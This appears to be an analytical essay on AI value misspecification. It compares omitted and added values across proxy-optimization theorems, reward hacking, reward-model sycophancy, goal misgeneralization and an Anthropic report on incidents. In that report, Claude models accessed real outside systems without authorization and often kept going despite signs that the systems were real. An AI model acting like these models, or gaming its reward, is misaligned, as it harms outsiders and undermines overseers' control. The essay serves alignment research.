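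*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that, besides finding concepts inside an AI, we need to know what the AI represents about them and whether it represents this as true or as a goal. "Harm to users" could be part of a prediction, a warning, a line in a novel or an aim. The toxic persona feature responds to the speech of morally dubious characters, and a model may need a feature like this just to understand a crime novel.

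Wang and colleagues also found several features related to sarcasm, fiction and descriptions of what not to do. A model that gives terrible advice because these features are active may be responding as if the conversation were satire. The advice could still hurt someone who followed it, but it would not show an intent to harm. A persona also does not always last. *The Assistant Axis* finds that a model's position on the line depends more on the user's latest message than on its previous position. Requests for practical explanations keep it close to the assistant, while emotional disclosures and questions about its own nature can move it away. We would not usually say that a person's values had changed and changed back within a few minutes.

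To tell whether a feature functions as a goal, researchers would have to check whether the AI chooses different means in different circumstances to bring about what the feature represents. This requires behavioural tests as well as access to the network.

Some philosophers would reject the mechanism rule. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses *interpretationism*, the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if attributing them to it is the best way to make sense of its behaviour. If only behaviour counts, the two versions of the assistant have the same desires, whatever their units record. If mechanisms count too, the versions may have different desires, but we cannot identify the difference just by finding y in one and q in the other, because each network contains both y and q.

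## What the classification predicts about outcomes

Classifying a fault as an omission or an addition would still be useful if it helped us predict how much harm the AI will do, even if no list of values is the right one. It is unclear whether omissions are generally worse than additions, though an AI with an extra hobby sounds safer than one with no concern for suffering.

### Attributes that the AI ignores

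*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) gives a well-known mathematical argument for fearing omissions. It describes each state of the world by a list of attributes, and a person's utility U rises with every attribute. A cost function C also rises with every attribute, and a state is possible only if C is zero or less, because money, time and space are limited. Each attribute has a lower bound. The person gives an AI a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the AI gradually changes the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

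If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lower bound (Theorem 1). To see why, suppose that a video site's AI has stopped making changes while the diversity of the videos, which is not in its proxy, is still above its lower bound. The AI could cut diversity slightly and use the freed resources to raise something in the proxy. That would increase the proxy's value, so the AI would not have stopped.

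This describes where the resources go, but the final state need not be bad. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which it is. For every level of utility, the set of states that stay within the resource limit and reach at least that level, ignoring the lower bounds, must be *compact*. Roughly, this means that you cannot keep moving in one direction forever without running out of resources or falling below that level. If the condition holds, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided that a missing attribute's lower bound is low enough. If it fails, there is no such guarantee. Diminishing returns help to satisfy the condition, because an AI that keeps raising one attribute by lowering another will then eventually lose more utility than it gains.

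Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers' utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and screen space. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. In the simulation, total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it started. The designers also end up worse off with every other pair of attributes.

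We can work out the final state by hand if no attribute can fall below zero. The best possible total is 20, with 5 of each attribute. The AI ends up with about 7.07 of each attribute in its proxy and none of the other two, a total of about 14.1. That is a loss for designers who started with a total of 18, but a gain for designers who started with 10. (Below zero, the square of an attribute grows as the attribute falls, so the example no longer fits the model.)

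### How low can things go?

The size of the loss therefore depends on the lower bounds, as Neth shows with a simpler example. Suppose that people value the sum of happiness, x, and beauty, y. Neither can fall below zero, and the limit on resources is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The best outcome has about 3.32 units each of happiness and beauty, a total of 6.64. An AI that values only happiness produces about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If people started with 3 units of each, their total falls from 6 to 4.25, a loss of 1.75. If they started with 2 of each, their total rises from 4 to 4.25, so deploying the AI was better than doing nothing.

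Now suppose the world can become positively ugly, so that beauty can fall as low as −10. The AI will take it there, even though this adds only about 0.07 units of happiness, and the total falls to about −5.7. The result has gone from mediocre to terrible, although the AI's values and its omission are the same as before.

Neth also objects that compactness excludes any utility function with a lower limit. If utility can never fall below some level, every feasible state has at least that much utility. The set of states that meet that level then includes some in which one attribute falls without end, so it is not compact. Yet such limits do not prevent harm. Neth uses an S-shaped curve to map the sum of happiness and beauty into the range from 0 to 1. People still rank outcomes in the same order, and the AI still sacrifices beauty, but the condition in Theorem 2 no longer holds.

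An omission can even be harmless. In another of Neth's examples, two features share a budget of 5, and people value the second twice as much as the first. An AI that values only the second spends the whole budget on it, which is what someone with the right values would do.

Neth proposes two better conditions for when an incomplete proxy does harm. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every possible state that is best for people, at least one feature missing from the proxy is above its minimum. The AI then cannot reach a best state, because it drives all the missing features to their minimums. *Actual Balance* holds if some missing feature is above its minimum today, and every possible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than today. In that case the AI eventually makes people worse off than if it had done nothing. The world with 3 units each of happiness and beauty meets both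 conditions, while the world with 2 of each meets only Minimal Balance.

Neth thinks Actual Balance is often plausible. A university department that maximizes its number of publications might do well to accept slightly less significant papers, but no number of worthless papers would make up for losing significance altogether. Actual Balance depends only on how people rank outcomes, not on the numbers assigned to them. But it assumes a list of features, and it applies only in the long run, without specifying how long that is.

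Theorem 1 also applies to added values. Neth points out that its proof requires the proxy to rise with the features it contains, but does not require people to value those features. If people value only x, the AI values only y, and the two compete for resources, x still falls to its minimum. The paperclip maximizer is an AI of this sort, and the theorem would predict the same outcome for human concerns whether we attributed the problem to the value it adds (paperclips) or the values it omits (everything else).

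### Valuing everything in the wrong proportions

An AI that omits no human values can do as much harm as one that omits some. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical training process that guarantees that an AI cares about every attribute people care about. The paper coins the term "tradeoff proxy" for such an AI, whose utility rises with each attribute, as human utility does.

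Cross and colleagues call a proxy *η-catastrophic* if human utility ends up at η or below, on average, as the AI's power to optimize the proxy grows without limit, whatever the starting point or method of optimization. The *frontier* is the set of outcomes in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. If the possible combinations of attributes are bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists if and only if human utility is η or less somewhere on the frontier (Theorem 6.1).

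The easy half of the proof is that an AI whose utility rises with every attribute always ends up on the frontier, so it can do no worse than the worst outcome there. For the other half, Cross and colleagues take any point on the frontier and show how to build a utility function that rises with every attribute and is highest only at that point.

In one example, an AI buys ingredients for a restaurant and prepares the meals. It values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and has accurate data on both. With a fixed budget, cheaper ingredients mean more meals but less satisfaction. The outcome with the most meals and no satisfaction is on the Pareto frontier, so some AI that genuinely values customer satisfaction will still choose it.

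Suppose neither happiness nor beauty can fall below zero. An AI that gives happiness at least 19 times as much weight as beauty will then produce 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, exactly as an AI that ignores beauty would. The two AIs behave differently only if beauty can become negative. In that case, an AI with a weight of 20 on happiness and 1 on beauty would reduce beauty to about −0.07, while the AI that ignores beauty would reduce it to −10. Whether a small weight is much better than none therefore depends on what the AI is able to do.

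Cross and colleagues prove only that such proxies exist, and they stress that they have no estimate of how likely training is to produce one. Caring about every attribute also provides some protection, because the AI reduces one attribute only when doing so increases another. A tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst possible outcome only if the set of possibilities has an odd shape, which they describe as "not terribly natural".

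### When a means becomes an end

Adding a value can be as destructive as omitting one. An AI can add a value by mistaking a means for an end. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health, her AI assistant may conclude that she enjoys vegetables. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves that even a slight mistake of this kind can lead to the worst possible result.

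Their example has three states: an ordinary state with a reward of 0, an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward, M. An AI can move from the ordinary state to the intermediate state and then to the goal, after which it returns to the ordinary state. Attempts to leave the ordinary state seldom succeed, but the AI can stay in the intermediate state indefinitely.

Suppose M is 100 and one attempt in a hundred succeeds. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the AI has learned to value the intermediate state at 2 instead of −1. By its own measure, a full cycle earns 102, or 1 per step, whereas staying in the intermediate state earns 2 per step. The AI therefore stays there forever, and its owner loses 1 per step.

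Marklund and colleagues measure how far an AI has confused means with ends by writing its reward, apart from a change of scale and starting point, as

(1 − β)r + βV

Here r is the true reward for being in a state, and V is how much better than average the future looks from that state. In the example with M = 100, β is only about 0.03. The paper proves that however small β is, the AI will get stuck if the goal is valuable enough and the ordinary state is hard enough to leave.

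This happens because the AI cannot reach the goal often, but can repeat a burdensome step towards it at will. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist an urge, such as the urge to wash their hands, at first for a minute and later for much longer. A cured patient no longer needs the therapist. An AI that came to value short periods of resistance as ends in themselves could therefore keep arranging them and never cure anyone.

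In other settings, an extra reward for a means does no harm if it is designed correctly. Marklund and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a learning agent for steering a bicycle closer to a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles around the goal, collecting the reward on each lap. If the researchers had also subtracted the same amount for moving away, a full circle would have given a total reward of zero. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues worked out how to add rewards without changing which policies an agent prefers. An agent with such a reward function has an extra term in its code but no added value, because it prefers the same policies as it would without the term.

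### How much of a reward is spurious?

It is tempting to measure additions by dividing a faulty reward into a good part and a bad part. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, does this for language models trained on human ratings. The reward for an answer is

r = αq + (1 − α)s

where q is the probability that the answer is acceptable and s is a spurious feature that the ratings happened to favour. Training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/λ), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A smaller λ lets the model move further from its original behaviour, so it means stronger optimization.

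For example, suppose a model is equally likely to give a sound answer (q = 0.9, s = 0) or a flattering one (q = 0.5, s = 1), and that α is 0.6. The sound answer's reward is 0.54 and the flattering answer's is 0.70. With λ = 1, the model flatters 54% of the time, only slightly more than before. With stronger optimization (λ = 0.05), it flatters 96% of the time, and average quality falls from 0.70 to 0.52. If α were 0.8, the sound answer would have the higher reward, and the same strong optimization would raise average quality to 0.87. The spurious part does harm only when it is large enough to give the worse answer the higher reward, and stronger optimization then increases the harm.

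Gans treats α as a measure of alignment, but the split is not unique. Even if we know r and q for every answer, we can choose any α below 1 and adjust s to keep r the same. With α = 0.3, the rewards in the example stay the same if s is about 0.39 for the sound answer and 0.79 for the flattering one. We cannot tell from the model's answers whether the reward is 60% or 30% true, because their probabilities depend only on r. The percentage is meaningful only if we define the spurious feature independently, for instance as the number of compliments in the answer.

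Marklund and colleagues were able to prove that their β is unique because the true reward and the environment together determine V. But someone could equally describe the same AI as having the true reward plus a bonus of 3 for being in the intermediate state, and would then have no reason to call its reward "3% confused".

### Nine faulty rewards

In an early set of experiments, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) sorted errors by type and recorded which ones did harm. For *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, they trained agents to control traffic, set pandemic restrictions, give insulin to a diabetic patient and play Riverraid, an Atari game about flying a plane. They wrote nine faulty rewards and checked whether agents that optimized them scored poorly on the true reward, especially as the agents' networks grew.

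| Type of error | Meaning | Rewards tested | Led to misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | Right concerns, wrong weights | 4 | 1 |
| Ontological | Different concerns used for the same concept | 4 | 3 |
| Scope | Right concerns, measured in too small an area | 1 | 1 |

Nine cases are too few to rank the categories, which also do not separate omissions from additions. One "ontological" error omitted the political cost from the pandemic reward and led to misalignment. Another added a penalty for shooting to the plane's reward and did not lead to misalignment.

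The details suggest that this result has an explanation other than omissions being worse. In the pandemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions before there were visible signs of infection, which protected health and the economy but would have been politically damaging. In Riverraid, larger networks shot less but flew better, so they survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints. The added penalty on shooting was harmless because this game also rewards survival. In a game that gave points only for shooting, the same penalty would presumably have ruined the score.

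The traffic agent shows how hard the errors are to sort. Pan and colleagues replaced the goal of short average journey times with high average speed. Agents with small networks let a car merge onto the motorway, but those with larger networks stopped it on the slip road so that the more numerous cars on the motorway did not have to slow down. We could say that the agent had added a concern for speed, omitted the delay to the people in the stopped car, or given those people too little weight.

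The amount of optimization also affected the results. With one misweighted reward in Riverraid, larger networks did not become misaligned, but when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward rose and then fell. Across the experiments, harm occurred even where the faulty and true rewards were strongly correlated.

### What does the predicting?

This calculation compares omissions and additions on equal terms. Suppose people value x + y and do not care about z, and none of the three can be negative. The table shows how much of x + y people get from different AIs under two resource limits.

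| What the AI values | Limit: x² + y² + z² ≤ 100 | Limit: x + y + z ≤ 10 |
|---|---|---|
| x + y, as people do | 14.1 | 10 |
| x only | 10 | 10 |
| x + y + 0.9z | 11.9 | 10 |
| x + y + 1.1z | 11.2 | 0 |
| x + y + 3z | 6.0 | 0 |

Under the first limit, the omission is worse than a mild addition but better than a strong one. Under the second, the omission does no harm, while an addition is harmless if its weight is below 1 and ruinous if it is above 1. If z used no resources, the addition would be harmless because the AI could have as much z as it liked without depriving anyone.

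Like all the theorems about missing attributes and tradeoffs, these comparisons assume the attributes x, y and z. None of them covers the case where someone describes the same world with different attributes, but we can infer what happens from the approval-seeking assistant. With x and y as the attributes, the assistant is a subset proxy, and Theorem 1 correctly predicts that y, the good that users get later, falls to zero. With the double-counting attributes m and n, the assistant is a tradeoff proxy. No attribute is missing, so Theorem 1 makes no prediction, but Theorem 6.1 applies. The assistant delivers a human total of 10, the lowest on the frontier. Users have the same experience under both descriptions, but in the second, nothing people value falls to its minimum, and m rises to its maximum.

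An AI can also omit a value without driving it to its minimum, if that value does not compete for resources with what the AI wants. Cross and colleagues illustrate a tradeoff proxy with people who value 2a + b and an AI that values a + 2b. If we call the AI's goal p and define q as a − b, then people value p + q and the AI values only p, so it omits q. If a and b cannot be negative and a² + b² is at most 100, the AI chooses about 4.5 of a and 8.9 of b. That makes q about −4.5, well above its minimum of −10. Theorem 1, which predicts that an omitted attribute falls to its minimum, does not apply here because it assumes that every attribute uses up resources. Lowering q from the AI's chosen outcome would free no resources for raising p.

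Competition for resources could narrow the choice of list. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that each attribute uses up resources and has its own lower bound, which favours x and y over m and n because the lowest possible n depends on m. But a list chosen this way would reflect the AI's situation more than its values. If the assistant moved to a job with different limits, the right list could change, and the assistant's omission could become a wrong weight without any change in what it wanted.

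### A bound that needs no list

There is a way to limit the damage without mentioning attributes at all. Let h be human utility and a the AI's utility, and suppose that they differ by at most ε for every outcome the AI could bring about. Let o be the outcome that is best for people and o′ the one the AI chooses. Then

h(o′) ≥ a(o′) − ε ≥ a(o) − ε ≥ h(o) − 2ε

The middle step holds because the AI's utility for o′ is at least as high as its utility for o, and the other two hold because the human and AI utilities never differ by more than ε. People therefore lose at most 2ε, however powerfully the AI optimizes. This bound holds even though, by Skalse and colleagues' theorem, the AI will reverse some human preferences between gambles unless its preferences match people's exactly.

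Adding 5 to the approval-seeking assistant's utility does not change its preferences. Its utility is then x + 5, while human utility is x + y. Since y lies between 0 and 10, the two never differ by more than 5, so people can lose at most 10. The actual loss is about 4.1, so the bound is loose. It is the same for all four descriptions of the assistant because changing the features does not change the utility of any outcome.

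The words "every outcome" are essential. In another of their models, Cross and colleagues assume that the AI's utility is extremely close to human utility except in a small region that a random test would almost never hit. They prove that, no matter how close the match or how small the region, some AI that passes the test will still seek the worst possible outcome, because its utility has a narrow spike there that a strong optimizer will find.

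In a simpler example, an AI controls two switches on a railway. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. The AI agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1, so it chooses the crash. If each of its values had been wrong by at most 0.05, people could have lost at most 0.1, and the trains would not have crashed.

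## What the classification predicts about detecting and correcting errors

Classifying an error as an omitted or added value could help engineers correct it, even if nothing determines which classification is right. Correcting an omission seems to require a new feature and examples in which that feature matters. For an addition, engineers seem to need examples that separate the extra feature from the intended one, so that the AI can learn to ignore the extra one. If these repairs differ, engineers can use the classification to choose between them.

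### Tests that measure too little or too much

Psychologists have long drawn a similar distinction for exams and questionnaires. They call what a test is supposed to measure its *construct*. Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) describes two main ways a test can fail to measure its construct. *Construct underrepresentation* means the test leaves out important parts of the construct. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means the scores also depend on something else. For example, on a history exam written in difficult prose, poor readers get lower marks than good readers who know the same amount of history. An irrelevant feature can also make a test too easy, as when a musician in a sight-reading exam already knows the piece.

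Examiners can fix the first fault by adding questions on the missing topics, and the second by simplifying the prose or choosing an obscure piece of music. Messick holds that every assessment has both faults to some degree, so examiners should look for both.

They can tell the faults apart because they first decide what the construct is, for instance by studying a job or a curriculum. Until then, what counts as irrelevant is "a tricky and contentious issue". Skill in explaining mathematical ideas may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge. But the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics had set standards for a broader construct, "mathematical power", which includes both knowledge and communication. Requiring written explanations therefore adds an irrelevant component to a test of knowledge, while a test of mathematical power is incomplete without them.

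A committee has the authority to define a mathematics exam, and the owner of a coffee robot can decide what matters in the same way, but no committee has the authority to define what people care about.

### Teaching a robot a missing feature

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that can detect an omission and ask for help. The robot's arm carries a cup, and its owner pushes the arm away from a laptop. If the robot has no feature for distance from the laptop, it can't interpret the push.

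To detect this, the robot assumes that people choose a correction τ with probability proportional to

e^(βR(τ))

where R is the reward according to the robot's current features. When β is large, people nearly always choose corrections that the robot would rate highly. When β is close to zero, their choices look random to the robot. It estimates β from the push, and if the estimate falls below a threshold, it concludes that a feature is missing.

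The robot then prompts the owner for *feature traces*. The owner holds the arm over the laptop, where the missing feature is strongest, and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. Each position on the way should have less of the feature than the one before, so a trace with 39 positions (the average in the experiments) gives 741 pairwise comparisons. A small neural network learns the feature from these comparisons. The robot adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero, then uses the original push to adjust the weight.

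In three tasks with one missing feature each, this method learned a reward closer to the true one than a standard method that learns from demonstrations did, even though the demonstrations contained more positions. Twelve volunteers taught features successfully in a simulator, but they all had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach. Teaching something as abstract as comfort would be harder.

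The method does not depend on how we describe the missing feature. Suppose a robot has a feature for x, the good a user gets now, but none for y, the good the user gets later. Its owner could teach it either y or the total, x + y. Either addition would let the robot express exactly the same set of rewards. Under both descriptions, the robot's old features could not express what the owner wanted, which is what matters for the method.

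Repairing an omission can also cause an addition. Bobu and colleagues found it surprisingly difficult to teach features when the network's input included both the positions and the orientation of the arm, because the network learned accidental correlations between them. They had to train it on one or the other.

### When a hidden feature produces spurious ones

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied such correlations in three simulated robot tasks. They trained a network to predict which of two attempts at a task was better, using 52,326 comparisons generated from the true reward. They then trained a robot to maximize the reward the network had learned.

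| Task | Network's accuracy on new comparisons | Robot's success with the learned reward | Robot's success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the reaching task, the network had learned a slight preference for fast-moving joints because fast movement correlated with high reward in the data, so the robot folded its arm and spun. This looks like an addition, and the obvious repair, removing the irrelevant features from the network's input, greatly improved the robot's performance.

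That repair did not help in the feeding task, because the spoon's position is relevant and there was no irrelevant feature to remove. In nearly all the attempts in the data, the spoon approached the person from the front, so the network learned to reward a low *signed* distance between spoon and mouth. A spoon behind the head has a negative distance, which the network rated better than a spoon at the mouth. We could say that the network had added a preference for going past the mouth or had omitted the harm in doing so. Either way, the obvious remedy is to include attempts in which the spoon goes past the mouth.

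Another experiment shows how an omission can cause additions. The researchers removed information about the food from the network's inputs but still based the comparisons on what happened to the food. The robot's success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, as it brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. Without this information, the network had put more weight on a joint angle and two parts of the robot's movements that had nothing to do with the true reward. An engineer who saw only those weights might diagnose an addition and remove them, when the better repair would be to restore the missing inputs.

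An engineer may even need to add a feature that the network could already compute. In the itch task, the network's inputs contained all the information needed to determine whether the robot had scratched properly, but the network learned the task much better when Tien and colleagues added a single "scratched" feature.

### Biases in reward models

Developers of language models face the same problem with *reward models*, networks that learn from people's choices how to score a language model's answers. A reward model may favour long or confident answers, or answers that agree with the user.

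*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests for such biases by changing one feature of an answer at a time. For example, it has a language model add jargon to an answer while keeping the length about the same. It then compares the reward model's choice between the two versions with the choice of most human judges. This is a good test for an addition, but someone has to choose which feature to change and which to hold fixed.

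Many repairs also start from a predetermined list of attributes. *BiasReducer* (2026) trains parts of an internal representation to track attributes such as length, sycophancy and confidence. *UNMASK* (2026) instead searches a set of human preferences for simple features that correlate with people's choices. It found length, formatting and apologetic refusals, none of which were specified in advance. But people still have to decide which of these are spurious, because an apologetic refusal could be an irrelevant habit of style or the right answer to a dangerous request.

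Removing a bias towards a feature can cause an omission if the feature was partly relevant. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments in which two methods of correcting for length made reward models less accurate overall. On questions where people preferred the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. The paper also argues that correcting one bias can push a language model towards related ones. A model that can no longer raise its score by writing more may instead sound more confident or agree more.

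Some biases are hard to separate from the intended reward. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found sycophancy in all five reward models it tested, on questions the models answered correctly when the user made no suggestion. Sycophancy lay along the same direction as the reward signal in these models, so subtracting that direction did not work well.

A bias is easier to find when the reward is a set of weights on a written list. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits such weights to the choices of language models that follow Anthropic's published principles for Claude. The principles discourage sycophancy, but its weight was positive for one of the three models, Google's Gemma. The researchers could see the error and correct it by increasing the penalty. They also studied gender discrimination, which depends on information missing from the list. A reward model is less able to learn such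 a bias, so leaving gender off the list gives some protection, whereas hiding the food from the feeding robot's network ruined its reward.

### The coin at the end of the level

An AI can learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles and enemies to collect a coin. Only the coin earns a reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

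The agent seems to have omitted the coin from its values and added the right-hand end of the level. These are separate claims about what it will do, and two tests could check them. The table shows what three imaginary agents would do if each could see the whole level.

| Test | Wants only the coin | Wants only to go right | Wants both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two routes end equally far right, one at the coin | Takes the route to the coin | Takes either | Takes the route to the coin |
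| The level has no coin | Has no preference | Goes right | Goes right |

The first test detects the omission, and the second detects the addition. If the agent could see only part of the level, the second test would be unreliable, because an agent that wanted only the coin might move right to search for it.

Counting how often an agent gets the coin is not enough, because it may run into the coin by accident. In the follow-up *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin had been moved, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the standard agent may just have been better at avoiding monsters and lava.

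Langosco and colleagues also examined the two parts of their agent. The critic estimates how much reward to expect, and the actor learns from these estimates how to move. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level, but a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, yet the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. So the critic had learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to go right. Even the added value therefore depends on which part of the agent we examine.

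Varying the coin's position during training addresses both faults. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere.

Engineers may be able to correct a wrong goal without knowing what it is. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the corner of a maze. If the cheese is elsewhere in only 1% of mazes, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 1% of the possible reward, so ordinary training may never correct it. The researchers instead made training favour mazes with high *regret*, where the mouse falls furthest short of the best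 possible result. A mouse that ignores the cheese does worst where the cheese is not in the corner, so training gives it more of those mazes.

Ordinary training needed the cheese to be elsewhere in about 10% of mazes, while the regret methods worked with 1%. These methods did worse in a game with keys and chests, where the program had trouble estimating the best possible result. They also need a correct reward in the unusual cases, and they fail if the program can neither find nor create such cases.

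### Too much drive or too little concern?

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) raises the same questions about far more capable systems. In four incidents, Claude models working on security exercises gained unauthorized access to real outside systems. They were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic identifies two faults: "biased reasoning" about whether the systems were real, and "recklessness", a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

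Recklessness could come from an excessive drive to finish the task or from too little concern for outsiders. If an AI weighs only those two things, the descriptions are equivalent, because tripling the drive has the same effect on its choices as cutting the concern to a third. We need something else to compare them with, such as effort. Here are three imaginary AIs, with made-up weights:

| | Value of finishing | Cost of harming an outsider | Cost of a unit of effort |
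|---|---|---|---|
| What people want | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Too driven | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| Too little concern | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Both faulty AIs will harm an outsider to finish the task. But the driven one will also spend five units of effort on a harmless task that is not worth it, while the unconcerned one will give up. If a safe route takes two more units of effort than a harmful one, the driven AI takes the safe route and the unconcerned one does not. (Dividing the driven AI's weights by four turns it into an AI that cares too little about both outsiders and effort, but it still behaves the same way in both tests.)

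Anthropic did not run these exact tests, but it replayed parts of the incidents with changes. Some results are evidence against an unlimited drive. When an internal research model was allowed to quit without penalty, it always quit within four turns of losing access to its original target. In another incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command to do so did not work.

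The evidence about concern is mixed. At one point in the most serious incident, stronger signs that the systems were real raised the share of replays in which Claude Mythos 5 said they might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It stopped continuing by the same route only when told outright that it had reached the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays. Claude Opus 4.7 already believed that its target was a real company. A notice that access was not permitted reduced its rate of action against the target from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer instruction reduced it to zero. Yet it questioned its own authorization in only 1.5% of replays. These models seem to have some concern for outsiders or for permission, but it seldom affects what they do unless someone else raises the subject.

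The model may also have persuaded itself that the people it affected were simulated, which would be neither an added nor an omitted value. Separate copies of Mythos 5 judged that 79% of the outputs the model had seen came from real systems, but during the incident it treated outputs as real in about 1% of its actions. An AI can care about real people and still harm them in this way. More examples of why outsiders matter would not correct the error, because the AI would first have to recognize that outsiders were involved.

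One of Anthropic's fixes applies whether the error is classified as an added value or an omitted one. The researchers take an ordinary training task, add a legitimate obstacle that makes it impossible, and reward the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. This discourages excessive drive and encourages respect for boundaries. On a scale from 1 to 10, biased reasoning averaged 5.2 in a version of Mythos 5 from the middle of training. The average fell to 2.8 after further training that included more of these tasks, but only to 4.1 in the released model, whose training left them out.

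The company had left these tasks out partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. It now considers the omission a mistake and doubts that the tasks contributed much to the laziness. But the worry shows where the two labels would lead to different training. If the fault is too much drive, engineers should also reward the model for giving up on hopeless tasks that threaten no one, though this could teach it to give up too soon. If the fault is too little concern, they should use tasks that the model can finish safely and reward it for taking the slower, safer route.

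### Which data each label recommends

Suppose people want x and do not care about z, and an AI gives x a weight of a and z a weight of b. People can teach it with three kinds of comparison:

- They prefer more x when z is the same, which requires a > 0.
- They prefer an extra unit of x to an extra unit of z, which requires a > b.
- They are indifferent to more z when x is the same, which requires b = 0.

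The CoinRun agent, with a = 0 and b = 1, gets all three kinds of comparison wrong. Moving the coin creates the second kind, which exposes the omission and the addition together. But training on that kind alone could end with a = 2 and b = 1. The agent would then go for the coin whenever it had to choose between the coin and going right, and only the third kind of comparison would reveal that it still gave weight to going right.

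The labels can also recommend different data for the same fault. The approval-seeking assistant values x, the good a user gets during the conversation, and ignores y, the good that comes later. An engineer who calls this an omission will compare replies that do equal good now but different amounts later. Any positive weight on y is consistent with those comparisons. With a weight of 0.1 on y and the resource limit x² + y² ≤ 100, the assistant would produce a total x + y of about 10.9, only slightly more than the original 10 and well below the possible 14.1.

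An engineer who calls the fault impatience will compare replies that do the same total good at different times. People are indifferent between these replies, so to match them, the assistant must give x and y equal weight. But the weights could be equal and still be zero or negative, so the engineer also needs at least one comparison in which the total differs. Either engineer would do best to collect both kinds of data.

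Both engineers also need to know how users fare after the conversation ends. The second engineer cannot measure impatience, x − y, without measuring y. Thumbs-up ratings given during the conversation do not contain that information, so under either label the engineers will have to follow up with users later.
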